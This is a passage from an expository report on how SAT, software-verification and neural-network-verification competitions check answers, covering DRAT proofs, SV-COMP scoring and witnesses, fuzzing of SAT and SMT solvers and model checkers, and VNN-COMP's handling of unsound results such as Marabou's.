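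Allen Van Gelder ran several special tracks for solvers that could certify their "unsatisfiable" answers. By 2020 every solver in the Main track had to write a proof for each such answer in the DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) format. A DRAT proof is essentially a list of clauses, in the order the solver derived them, that ends with the empty clause. The solver doesn't have to explain how it derived each clause. For each one, the checker assumes that every literal in the clause is false and propagates, as a solver does after a guess. If this leads to a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones, and the checker adds it to the formula.

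Take the nine clauses that ask for three pigeons in two holes. The solver learned only one clause, "not 1A", before it reached the final contradiction, so the whole proof has two lines:

1. not 1A
2. the empty clause

For line 1, the checker assumes that 1A is true. Propagation leads to the same conflict in hole B that the solver found, so the checker accepts the line. Line 2 has no literals, so the checker assumes nothing, but "not 1A" is now part of the formula, and propagation leads to the solver's second conflict, in hole A, which completes the proof.

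If a bug in the solver drops line 1 from the file, the checker starts with the empty clause. Each of the nine original clauses still has two open literals, so propagation cannot start. The checker rejects the proof, although the formula is unsatisfiable.

DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided that they cannot turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. Such a clause must contain a literal z with a special property: resolving the clause with any existing clause that contains "not z" gives a clause that passes the propagation test. If a solution of the formula violates the new clause, switching z to true repairs it without breaking any other clause. A solver can use this to introduce z as a name for "x and y", with three clauses:

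- "z or not x or not y" passes because no clause contains "not z" yet.
- "not z or x" passes because resolving it with the clause above gives "x or not x or not y", which is always true.
- "not z or y" passes for the same reason.

DRAT proofs can therefore use the new variables of extended resolution, which allow short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas. A proof can also include deletions, which save time by letting the checker drop clauses it no longer needs. Deletions are safe because removing a clause never makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

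In 2020 the program DRAT-trim replayed each proof and rewrote it in a more detailed format called LRAT, in which each step cites the clauses it depends on. A second program, cake_lpr, then checked the rewritten proof. Proof checkers can have bugs too, so computer scientists have formally verified cake_lpr. According to Froleyks and colleagues, cake_lpr sometimes ran out of time or memory, but it never rejected a proof that DRAT-trim had accepted. Replaying a proof can take longer than finding it. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula, and the checkers had 45,000 seconds per proof.

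The organisers disqualify a solver that gives a wrong answer. If the answer is right but the proof fails, they move the solver to a side track called No-Limits, where it can't win a Main track award. If the proof checker, DRAT-trim, runs out of time, the formula counts as unsolved. Of the 64 entries in 2020, the organisers removed four from the Main track for invalid proofs and disqualified six for printing assignments that did not satisfy the formula.

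Solvers in the Parallel track, which spread the work over many processor cores, did not have to write proofs in 2020 because nobody knew an efficient way to do it. A wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" could still go unnoticed in that track. In the Main track, SAT Competition (2025) let entrants choose between proof checkers, and the SAT Competition rules for 2026 list DPR, GRAT and VeriPB. VeriPB works with inequalities, so a solver that uses counting arguments can write them down directly.

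### Programs with expected verdicts

An SV-COMP test, or task, consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. The property may be, for example, that the program never calls a certain error function, never overflows a signed integer or always terminates. A verifier answers "true" if the property holds and "false" if the program violates it. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, count 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java. The scores have been the same since 2021:

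| Verifier's answer | The property holds | The program violates it |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +2 | −32 (wrong proof) |
| "False" | −16 (false alarm) | +1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

A tool loses twice as many points for missing a bug as for raising a false alarm. It also gains twice as many for a correct "true" as for a correct "false", so for either verdict the penalty for being wrong is 16 times the reward for being right. Guessing either verdict therefore raises the tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time.

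In some categories, this is not strict enough. SV-COMP (2026) lists a category on integer overflow in concurrent programs, in which the property holds for 660 of the 668 tasks. A program that only printed "true" would have scored 660 × 2 − 8 × 32 = 1,064 points. Only two verifiers scored higher, iekke with 1,158 and Deagle with 1,150. The organisers don't award medals for single categories like this one, but a good score in it is weak evidence that a verifier can find overflows.

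To keep big categories from swamping small ones, the organisers weight all categories in a group equally. If category i has nᵢ tasks and a verifier scores sᵢ points in it, its score for a group of k categories is

score = (s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) · (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k

This weighting decided the overall C ranking in 2026. UAutomizer won, although it solved 16,550 tasks and CPAchecker solved 21,632. Without the weighting, CPAchecker would have won by roughly 35,500 points to 28,000. Most of that lead came from the Hardness category, which has 6,789 tasks and where CPAchecker scored 8,628 points to UAutomizer's 664. One large family of similar tests can change the winner unless the organisers limit its influence, as this weighting and the SAT Competition's cap per author do.

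Even the medallists gave some wrong answers in 2026:

| Verifier | Group and rank | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | All C tasks, 1st | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | All C tasks, 2nd | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | All C tasks, 3rd | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |
| Deagle | Concurrent C programs, 1st | 2,513 | 1 | 3 |
| iekke | Concurrent C programs, 3rd | 2,473 | 44 | 22 |
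| JBMC | All Java tasks, 1st | 1,033 | 1 | 13 |

The three best C verifiers gave fewer than one wrong answer per thousand. JBMC won the Java ranking even though it declared 13 faulty programs correct, which was about 1% of its answers. Unsolved tasks were far more common than wrong answers. The best verifier at showing whether a program can reach an error solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks.

### Witnesses and the tools that check them

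A verifier can guess the right verdict, so in many categories it must also provide a witness to support its answer. Suppose a program starts with x = 0, adds 2 to x an unknown number of times and reports an error if x is ever odd. A correctness witness might state that "x is even at the start of every round of the loop". Another tool, a validator, can check that this statement holds when the loop begins, that each round preserves it and that it rules out the error. For a faulty program, a violation witness describes a way to reach the error, for instance by recording which inputs or branches lead there.

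A correct verdict earns points only if at least one validator confirms the required witness. In 2026 ESBMC-kind solved 7,273 reachability tasks but got no points for another 2,456 correct verdicts because no validator confirmed their witnesses. The organisers had cut the time limit for checking a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task.

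This is weaker protection than the SAT Competition's proofs. For programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complex memory use, the witness formats can't yet express why a program is correct, so a "true" counts if it matches the expected verdict. The same rule applies in the overflow category in which always printing "true" would have come third. Several validators, including those of CPAchecker and UAutomizer, also come from the same projects as competing verifiers, and a verifier and a validator that share code can make the same mistake.

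Validators also make mistakes. After a 2022 study showed that their results left much room for improvement, the organisers began ranking validators too in 2023. To do this, they need to know which witnesses are correct, but there are far too many to check by hand. They settle most cases by a vote, according to the slides *SV-COMP 2025* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025). If at least two validators reach a decision on a witness and at least 75% of them agree, the majority view becomes the expected answer; otherwise, the witness doesn't count.

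Voting is a form of tool comparison and fails in the same way when validators that share an error outvote the one that is right. It also leaves many witnesses undecided. In 2025 the vote settled only 29% of the violation witnesses in the newer format and 71% of the correctness witnesses. The share of those correctness witnesses that were voted wrong rounds to 0%, so a validator that confirmed every correctness witness would have looked almost perfect.

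Some witnesses have a known answer, so no vote is needed to decide whether they are valid. When a verifier gives a wrong verdict, for example, its witness must also be wrong. In 2025 the organisers also added 103 handwritten witnesses, which *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports as 3 correctness witnesses and 100 violation witnesses. The maximum scores, 6 and 150, show that all three correctness witnesses were valid and that the violation witnesses included both valid and invalid ones. UAutomizer and CPAchecker got all three correctness witnesses right, but so would a validator that accepted every witness. On the violation witnesses, the validator Witch scored the full 150 points and no other validator scored above zero, though some may not have entered.

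The 2026 set had 135 handwritten witnesses, 18 for correctness and 117 for violations, and this time both groups included invalid ones. Mopsa was the best validator of correctness witnesses, with 14 points out of 27. MetaVal judged 16 of the 18 correctly, four more than Mopsa, but finished behind it because it confirmed one invalid witness. Witch again led on violation witnesses, with 163 points out of 176, and the next validator scored 24. The validators' scores therefore differ much more on the handwritten witnesses than on the generated ones, although the handwritten set still has very few correctness witnesses.

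### Tuning to public tests

Developers can adapt their tools to tests they can see, and SV-COMP's tasks are public. During a training phase, the organisers run each new version of a tool on the tasks and send back the results so that its developers can fix bugs. The 2026 training phase took 7.5 million runs, seven times as many as the final evaluation. The organisers freeze the task set about two weeks before training ends. A verifier has therefore normally run on every task before the final evaluation, and its few wrong answers there are weak evidence of how often it will be wrong on a new program.

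Beyer and Strejček's stated aims include providing a public benchmark set that any researcher can use and speeding up the transfer of new methods to industry. They say only that the results show what tools can achieve "on the given benchmark set". They also keep adding tasks. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of C tasks grew by about 3,000, and the number of tasks based on an Intel security module rose from 146 to 836.

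The scores of unmaintained verifiers hint at how much the familiar tasks matter. The organisers run some old verifiers every year without help from their developers. One of these, the Java verifier SPF, scored 184 points in 2025 and −4,741 in 2026, after the number of ranked Java tasks rose from 673 to 1,731. Part of the fall may be unrelated to tuning, because the 2026 ranking also included a second property, the absence of runtime exceptions.

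The SAT Competition uses new formulas to counter tuning. Solvers in the No-Limits track could look up the answers to old formulas in a table, so Froleyks and colleagues ranked that track on the new formulas only. The top solvers were the same as in the Main track, and the researchers take this as a sign that the results are stable. This is a mild test, because old formulas made up only a quarter of the Main track's set, and a new formula may still come from a familiar kind of problem.

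In 2020 the SAT Competition's organisers could not enter their own solvers. SV-COMP does not separate organisers from entrants in this way. Of its organisers, Beyer has co-written papers on CPAchecker, and Strejček on Witch. As safeguards, SV-COMP makes its tasks, tools and results public and gives every registered tool a representative on the jury.

### When the expected verdict is wrong

A mistake in a task's expected verdict in SV-COMP would penalise the tools that got the task right. The organisers rely on the competing teams to find such mistakes. After the final runs, each team inspects its results and can challenge a task, and the organisers exclude from the scores any task that changes after the freeze. In 2026 they excluded 53 tasks on concurrent programs and 15 on reachability, though not every exclusion means the verdict was wrong.

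The heavy penalties help expose wrong verdicts, because a team that loses 16 or 32 points on a task has good reason to look at it closely. But if the recorded verdict is wrong and every tool agrees with it, no team loses points and nobody is likely to challenge it. Teams that gain from a mistake also have little reason to report it.

Sometimes the property being checked is hard to define. One part of memory safety requires a program to keep track of all the memory it has allocated, and the organisers rewrote the definition for 2025 because the old one was ambiguous. C and Java also lack a clear formal definition of what each program does. In 2026 the organisers tried out 254 tasks in SV-LIB, a new format for verification tasks with such a definition.

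## Fuzzing SAT solvers, SMT solvers and model checkers

Competition benchmarks are poor for finding bugs that developers have missed, because the developers have usually run their tools on them already and a solver may spend more than an hour on one large formula. Fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, works best when the inputs are small and unusual. A fuzzer can try dozens of formulas a second, including combinations not found in real applications.

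### Random formulas for SAT solvers

Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010), in *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, wrote three generators for SAT solvers. All three are grammar-based, which means that they follow the rules of the input format, so the solver doesn't simply reject the file. The researchers wanted most formulas to be easy, because a fuzzer that tests five formulas an hour is unlikely to find anything. But trivial formulas don't exercise a solver enough, so the generators aim somewhere in between:

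- 3SATGen draws random 3-SAT formulas with 10 to 400 variables and three to five clauses per variable, which is around the hardness peak.
- CNFuzz arranges the variables in up to 20 layers. A clause takes each of its variables from its own layer with probability 1/2, from the layer before with probability 1/4, and so on. This gives the formula some of the local structure of industrial problems.
- FuzzSAT wires up a random circuit of logic gates with up to 100 inputs, translates it into clauses and adds a few random clauses.

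Each generator produced 10,000 formulas, and the solvers had 30 seconds per formula. Each test run took one to three hours. Six of the 13 solvers from the 2007 SAT competition failed, including two versions of Barcelogic, and five of the six gave wrong answers. RSat and PicoSAT, which had come first and second in the industrial category, were also among the six. Of 16 solvers from the 2009 competition, three failed. ManySAT and MiniSat-9z crashed, and March_hi printed assignments that did not satisfy the formula. None of the 16 gave a wrong verdict.

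No single generator found all the faults. Only FuzzSAT exposed PicoSAT's wrong answers, and only CNFuzz found faults in the corrected version of Barcelogic. 3SATGen found faults in three of the six solvers from 2007, which surprised the researchers, since developers typically test their solvers on random 3-SAT formulas.

Brummayer and colleagues checked every assignment the solvers returned and compared the solvers' answers with each other. If all the solvers answered "unsatisfiable", the researchers looked no further, because they thought it highly unlikely that every solver was wrong. They would have missed an error that all the solvers shared. The SAT Competition's Main track has since closed this gap by requiring proofs of unsatisfiability.

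### Shrinking a failing formula

A random formula that crashes a solver may have a thousand clauses, nearly all of them irrelevant to the crash. Delta debugging removes the irrelevant clauses automatically by repeatedly deleting part of the input and rerunning the solver. If the failure persists, the debugger keeps the deletion, and otherwise it undoes it. Brummayer and colleagues' debugger tries deleting large groups of clauses first, then smaller groups, single clauses, and finally single literals.

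Suppose that a solver crashes whenever one clause consists of a single literal and another clause contains the negation of that literal. In this invented formula, clauses 3 and 5 trigger the crash:

1. a or b
2. not a or d
3. c
4. b or not d
5. not c or d or not e
6. a or e
7. not b or e
8. not a or not e

| Deletion tried | Still crashes? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 1–4 | No | All eight clauses |
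| Clauses 5–8 | No | All eight clauses |
| Clauses 1 and 2 | Yes | Clauses 3–8 |
| Clauses 3 and 4 | No | Clauses 3–8 |
| Clauses 5 and 6 | No | Clauses 3–8 |
| Clauses 7 and 8 | Yes | Clauses 3–6 |
| Clause 3 | No | Clauses 3–6 |
| Clause 4 | Yes | Clauses 3, 5 and 6 |
| Clause 5 | No | Clauses 3, 5 and 6 |
| Clause 6 | Yes | Clauses 3 and 5 |
| "d" in clause 5 | Yes | "c" and "not c or not e" |
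| "not e" in clause 5 | Yes | "c" and "not c" |

In Brummayer and colleagues' experiments, yQuaffle, a solver for formulas with "for all" and "there exists", aborted on the last two clauses.

The researchers consider deleting literals essential. Deleting clauses can only make a formula easier to satisfy, and many failures disappear before the formula is small. Deleting literals makes the formula harder to satisfy again.

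One formula that PicoSAT got wrong shrank from more than a thousand clauses to four: "q", "not q or p", "not q or not p" and "not r or not s". The first three cannot all be true, but PicoSAT printed a solution with p, q and r true and s false. The fourth clause plays no part in the contradiction, but the shrinking did not remove it, so the bug presumably depended on it, which gives the developer a clue. Another solver, March_ks, printed a solution to an unsatisfiable formula of five clauses, along with a message that the solution had been verified.

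Some files that trigger failures shrink much less than others. Files that crashed MiniSat-9z lost 98.8% of their size on average, but those for RSat lost only about a third. Brummayer and colleagues suspect that RSat's bugs appear only after the solver has done a certain amount of work.

An input that triggers a wrong answer is also harder to shrink than one that triggers a crash, because deleting part of it can change the correct answer. Brummayer and colleagues therefore ran both the tested solver and a trusted one after each deletion, and kept the deletion only if the two still disagreed.

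### Fusing two formulas into one

Among SMT solvers, which also handle numbers and strings, fuzzers most often test Z3 and CVC4 (now cvc5). Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, describe a way to build a formula with a known answer out of two existing ones. Take two satisfiable formulas that share no variables:

φ₁: x > 0 and x > 1
φ₂: y < 0 and y < 1

Introduce a new variable z, intended to equal x + y. Then x can be written as z − y, and y as z − x. Replace some occurrences of x and y in this way, here the second x and the first y, and join the two formulas with "and":

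x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The result must be satisfiable. Suppose x = 2 is a solution of φ₁ and y = −1 is a solution of φ₂, and let z be their sum, 1. Then z − y equals 2, the same as the x it replaced, and z − x equals −1, the same as the y it replaced, so every condition keeps its truth value. The same argument works for any two satisfiable formulas, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

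Combining two unsatisfiable formulas requires an extra condition. Replacing the second x in "x > 0 and x < 0" with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 satisfy, because nothing forces z to equal x + y. The tool, YinYang, therefore adds z = x + y as a separate condition. It also joins the two formulas with "or", which probably makes them harder for the solver to refute. Other ways of combining the variables also work. For strings, z can be x followed by y, and the tool recovers x by taking as many characters from the start of z as x has.

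YinYang started from 75,097 existing formulas, most of them from the library that supplies the yearly SMT competition. Winterer and colleagues expected the original formulas to reveal few bugs, since Z3 and CVC4 had already run on them. In four months, the tool generated about 800 million new formulas from them. The solvers' developers confirmed 45 bugs, 37 in Z3 and 8 in CVC4. Of these, 29 caused wrong answers, and eight of those 29 also affected a Z3 release from three years earlier.

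The new variable was needed to expose most of the bugs that Winterer and colleagues rechecked. When they joined the original pairs of formulas without it, only five of 50 reported bugs reappeared. Z3 and CVC4 both answered "satisfiable" for one fused formula that was unsatisfiable by construction, so comparing the two solvers would have missed the error.

However, the method partly depends on the tools it tests. Winterer and colleagues used Z3 to sort the starting formulas into satisfiable and unsatisfiable, and cross-checked the result with CVC4. If both solvers had been wrong about a starting formula, the "known" answer for formulas generated from it could have been wrong too.

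### STORM and operator mutation

A tool called STORM, which Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, present, doesn't need to know whether its starting formula is satisfiable. It breaks the formula into its conditions, picks values for the variables and works out which conditions are true. Suppose that the conditions are "x > 3" and "y = x" and the values are x = 1 and y = 1. The first condition is false and the second is true. STORM combines conditions with "and" and "not", keeping track of the truth value of each combination. It then builds a new formula from combinations that are true and negations of those that are false, such as

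not (x > 3 and y = x), y = x

The chosen values satisfy every line, so the new formula is always satisfiable, even if the original was not. STORM can therefore detect only wrong "unsatisfiable" answers, the errors that could lead a program verifier to approve faulty code.

Mansur and colleagues tested seven solvers and found 29 such errors in three of them, all confirmed by the developers. None of the starting formulas triggered any of the errors. One error, in a simplification routine of Z3, appeared on these three lines:

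not B, not (not A and B), A

Setting A to true and B to false satisfies all three, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". When the researchers wrote the same requirement as "not B and A", the error did not appear. A bug can therefore depend on how a formula is written, and a benchmark collection contains only a few of the ways to write each formula.

STORM shrinks a failing formula by running its generator on it again with lower limits on length and nesting, so every smaller formula is still satisfiable by construction. Ordinary delta debugging could turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, and for a new solver feature there may be no second solver to check the result against. STORM reduced the formula behind the simplification error from 194 lines to 17.

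Winterer, Zhang and Su tried something simpler in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020). Their tool OpFuzz replaces an operator with another that accepts the same types of data, for example "<" with "≥". This can change the answer, so the tool has to run at least two solvers and look for disagreements. OpFuzz took only 212 lines of Python to write, and within a year it led to far more confirmed bugs than the other two tools:

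| Tool | Source of the right answer | Solvers tested | Confirmed bugs | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | Known by construction | Z3, CVC4 | 45 | 29 (64%) |
| STORM | Known by construction, always satisfiable | Seven, including Z3 and CVC4 | 29 | 29 (the researchers counted nothing else) |
| OpFuzz | Comparison of solvers | Z3, CVC4 | 819 | 184 of 501 at an earlier count (37%) |

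The table doesn't show which method is best, since the campaigns differed in length and in what the researchers reported. In *Fusion*, yinyang's makers recommend OpFuzz when several suitable solvers are available and semantic fusion when there is only one. By default, yinyang ignores starting files larger than about 20 kilobytes, according to its *Basic usage*.

Solver developers began to use these tools before releasing new features. The Yices2 developers asked for a STORM test of a new component and merged it into the main version shortly after the test found no errors. While making Z3's string solver Z3str3 faster, its developers used STORM's formulas as a regression test, which exposed further errors.

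### Fuzzing software model checkers

Software model checkers, such as the SV-COMP entrant CPAchecker, check whether any possible execution of a program reaches an error. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in Software Model Checkers* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2019) tests them on programs that take no input and always stop. Such a program does the same thing every time, so running it once shows whether the model checker should report an error.

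The tool MCFuzz adds a counter to each branch of the program, runs the program and records the final counts. It then adds a check at the end that reports an error if any count differs from the recorded one. The error can never occur, so a model checker that returns "unsafe" is wrong.

One test program creates an array of three numbers but specifies only the first, as 1, so C sets the other two to 0. A loop counts the entries equal to 1, and the recorded count is 1. CPAchecker instead filled the whole array with ones and reported that the error could occur. An earlier bug fix had introduced this mistake.

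Starting from 4,609 small programs in the GCC compiler's test suite, Zhang and colleagues found 36 bugs in CPAchecker, 10 in CBMC and 16 in SeaHorn. The developers had confirmed 58 of these 62 bugs and fixed 20. One bug arose because SeaHorn's front end replaced a loop with a library function that SeaHorn did not support. Another made CPAchecker crash on a program with a variable named "false", because its SMT solver reserves that word.

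Since the error can never occur in these tests, they reveal only false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also tried an older variant that places an error in one branch at a time and runs the program to see whether it reaches the error. This exposed a bug that made CPAchecker call a program safe although every run reached the error. Such a failure is more dangerous than a false alarm, and the counting tests had missed it although they found the most bugs.

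Zhang and colleagues then repeated the counting tests with programs from SV-COMP. They made 5,615 tests from 1,123 programs, more than they had made from the GCC programs. These tests revealed only five bugs, two of them already known, compared with 61 from the GCC tests. The researchers explain that the developers had already tested their tools thoroughly on the competition's programs. Many of the remaining mismatches came from programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, so any answer is acceptable.

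### Generators written by language models

Solvers keep gaining new features, and developers must extend a fuzzer to cover each one. Researchers first had language models write whole test formulas, but about half were invalid, and calling a model for every test was slow. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead used GPT-4 to write test generators. The model reads the documentation for one kind of data, such as strings or sets, summarises the rules for writing formulas about it, and writes a Python program that produces random conditions.

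The tool then tests each generator on 20 sample conditions. If the solvers cannot parse some of them, it sends the error messages back to the language model to correct the generator, for up to ten rounds. For some of the more complex kinds of data, these corrections raised the share of valid conditions from less than 30% to more than 80%. After that, the fuzzer can run the generators any number of times without the language model.

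Once4All puts the new conditions into the "skeletons" of old formulas, most of which had triggered bugs. For example, it takes "T = 0 or T < 1", removes both conditions and fills the gaps with conditions on whether T's remainder is divisible by 3 and whether a string is empty. Then it compares the results from Z3 and cvc5. If only one of them has a feature, it compares different versions of that solver.

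About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. The reports covered 35 crashes, six invalid solutions and only four wrong answers. Eleven of the bugs involved new or solver-specific features that earlier fuzzers could not test. For instance, a missing multiplication in cvc5's finite field arithmetic led to wrong solutions. Most of the bugs existed only in development versions, but three had been in Z3 for more than six years.

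The language model seems to help mainly by turning loosely written documentation into a working generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced generators that found about as many bugs as GPT-4's. Without the skeletons, however, the tool found only some of the bugs. Researchers are also extending fuzzing from errors to performance problems. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) uses answer-preserving changes, the idea behind semantic fusion, to look for slow performance on floating-point formulas.

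### What a bug count measures

Failing inputs far outnumber bugs. FuzzSAT crashed MiniSat-9z with 852 of its 10,000 formulas, but the shrunken files averaged 10 bytes, about the length of a header line with no clauses, so a single fault may explain most of the crashes. Sun and colleagues had 727 failing formulas for their 45 reports. They grouped crashes by where in the code they happened and wrong answers by the kind of data involved. They reported one case from each group, then retested the others after the developers fixed it. Two reports were still duplicates.

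Bug counts also depend on which settings the researchers test. Winterer and colleagues' project website, testsmt, lists 1,664 bugs in Z3 and CVC4/cvc5. Only 952 (57%) occur with the default settings, and 463 are wrong answers. Even "default" can be ambiguous. Winterer and colleagues describe their semantic fusion campaign as a test of default solvers, but for strings they set Z3 to use Z3str3, which Mansur and colleagues say is not its default string solver. Strings accounted for 18 of the 37 confirmed Z3 bugs, so the campaign may reveal less about ordinary use than the total suggests.

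None of these campaigns estimates how many bugs remain. Sun and colleagues' formulas triggered a failure about once in 14,000 tries, but that rate applies to their generators, not to formulas that users write. Many bugs can remain even after earlier campaigns have found a lot of them. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input Space Exploration*, found 518 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 in six months, after the OpFuzz campaign had reported more than a thousand.

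Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times. The same calculation underestimates the number of bugs in the model checkers. Placing errors in single branches found 52 bugs and counting found 61, with 51 found by both. That gives an estimate of 52 × 61 / 51 ≈ 62 bugs in total, the same number the two searches had already found. The SV-COMP programs then revealed three more. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, but both started from the same GCC programs and so were likely to miss the same bugs.

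## The neural network verification competition

Neural network verifiers are newer than SAT solvers and software verifiers, and their developers have fewer ways to check whether an answer is right. Much of the public evidence about these verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. Its organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance, so they rely on the results of other competing tools to reveal a tool's mistakes. This failed in 2023, when one tool reported proofs for an entire benchmark and the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

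### How a verifier proves robustness

Verifiers are usually used to check whether a network's answer stays correct for every input within distance ε of a given input, x₀. As in the example of the handwritten 7, h(x) is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, and the verifier has to prove that h(x) > 0 for every permitted x or find a counterexample. A small colour picture from the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers, and testing only the combinations of their lowest and highest permitted values would take 2^3072 runs.

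Verifiers instead push whole ranges of values through the network. Take an invented network with one input x and two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x),  b = max(0, −x),  h = 1.5 − a − b

These neurons are ReLUs, a very common kind, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose that x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so x lies between −1 and 1. Then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and h is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. These bounds, called interval bounds, are sound because h never falls below −0.5, but they are too loose to show whether h is always positive. The calculation allows a and b to both be 1, which no value of x can achieve.

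Branch-and-bound splits the problem and recomputes the bounds for each part. If x ≥ 0, then b is 0 and h is at least 0.5. If x ≤ 0, then a is 0 and h is also at least 0.5. Both lower bounds are positive, so the verifier has proved the property. With ε = 2, the same split gives a lower bound of −0.5 in each part. Running the network on x = 2 gives h = −0.5, which is a counterexample.

Both neurons in the example are unstable, meaning that each is on for some permitted inputs and off for others. Once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, fixing it as on or off, the network is linear on each piece, and the verifier can compute its minimum there exactly. A verifier that keeps splitting is therefore complete for ReLU networks. But k unstable neurons can produce 2^k pieces, so developers put much of their effort into bounds that make splits unnecessary.

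One such improvement bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, a never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and b never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the verifier can show without any split that a + b is at most 1 and h is at least 0.5. This kind of simplified over-estimate is called a relaxation. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and works on many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

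Many verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random permitted input and repeatedly takes small steps that lower h.

### Scoring, and who chooses the tests

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for "unknown". Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. Instances are grouped into benchmarks, such as one network with 100 pictures. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scores. A negative total on a benchmark counts as 0, so a tool can't lose more than it could have gained there.

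Tool teams propose many of the benchmarks and vote on all of them. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) introduced the voting system in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and those with fewer votes go into an extended track with its own ranking. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of these benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. The 2026 competition report has nine authors, six of whom also belonged to teams that entered.

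The organisers have no answer key, so they use counterexamples to judge the tools' answers. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the input does violate the property, every tool that answered "verified" loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, "verified" counts as correct.

The competition's scoring can reward tools that prove nothing. On four of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, with 484 instances between them, no tool produced an accepted counterexample. A program that only printed "verified" would have scored 100 on each. It would also have scored 73 on the LinearizeNN benchmark, where 59 of the 60 properties held, and 4 on another. Based on the results Ladner and colleagues published, its total would have been about 477 points, higher than the scores of two of the 13 real entrants.

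One of those two, SobolBox, makes more sophisticated guesses. It runs the network on well-spread sample inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and answers "verified" if the range between them contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". They earn the same points as proofs, and SobolBox got the full 100 on LinearizeNN.

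*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) points out that developers also see the benchmarks beforehand and adapt their code and settings to them. König instead ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images for each. The tools solved different instances. On 2,500 instances with handwritten digits and ReLU networks, five CPU-based verifiers together proved 1,744 properties, but only four of these were proved by all five. Comparing the tools' answers is a weak check if so few of them reach an answer on the same instance.

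### Marabou and the vision transformers

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to each other. Transformers are hard to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, so the team used two very small ones, with two and three layers. Verification tools had to determine whether the transformers could classify a CIFAR-10 picture differently if each pixel value moved by at most 1/255, one step of brightness.

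The team ran PGD from 1,000 random starting points, with 100 steps each, and removed every picture for which this found a counterexample. It also removed the pictures that basic linear bounds could easily prove robust, then drew 100 pictures per network from the rest. This filtering made the benchmark a good measure of progress, since simple methods could not score on it. But it also removed nearly all the instances on which a false "verified" would have shown up.

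Marabou, a verifier from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reported every instance as verified. No participant had found a counterexample to any of them, so the answers were accepted under the rules. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that the answers were unsound.

Brix and colleagues describe the cause in a footnote. For these networks, Marabou first computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program. The constraints described a counterexample, so Marabou treated a result of "infeasible" as proof that none existed and the property held. But Gurobi could return "infeasible" on problems where counterexamples were expected. Marabou's developers were still working on the issue in 2024. That year they entered Marabou in eleven benchmarks, not including the vision transformers, and came third overall.

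A property can be true even if a tool's proof of it is unsound. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances in this benchmark, so many of Marabou's answers were probably right by luck. The episode led Zhou and colleagues to build SoundnessBench, a set of networks with planted counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team also keeps about 18% violated instances in its CIFAR-100 benchmark to help expose unsound tools. It left the vision transformers unchanged but warned that they may not reveal unsoundness.

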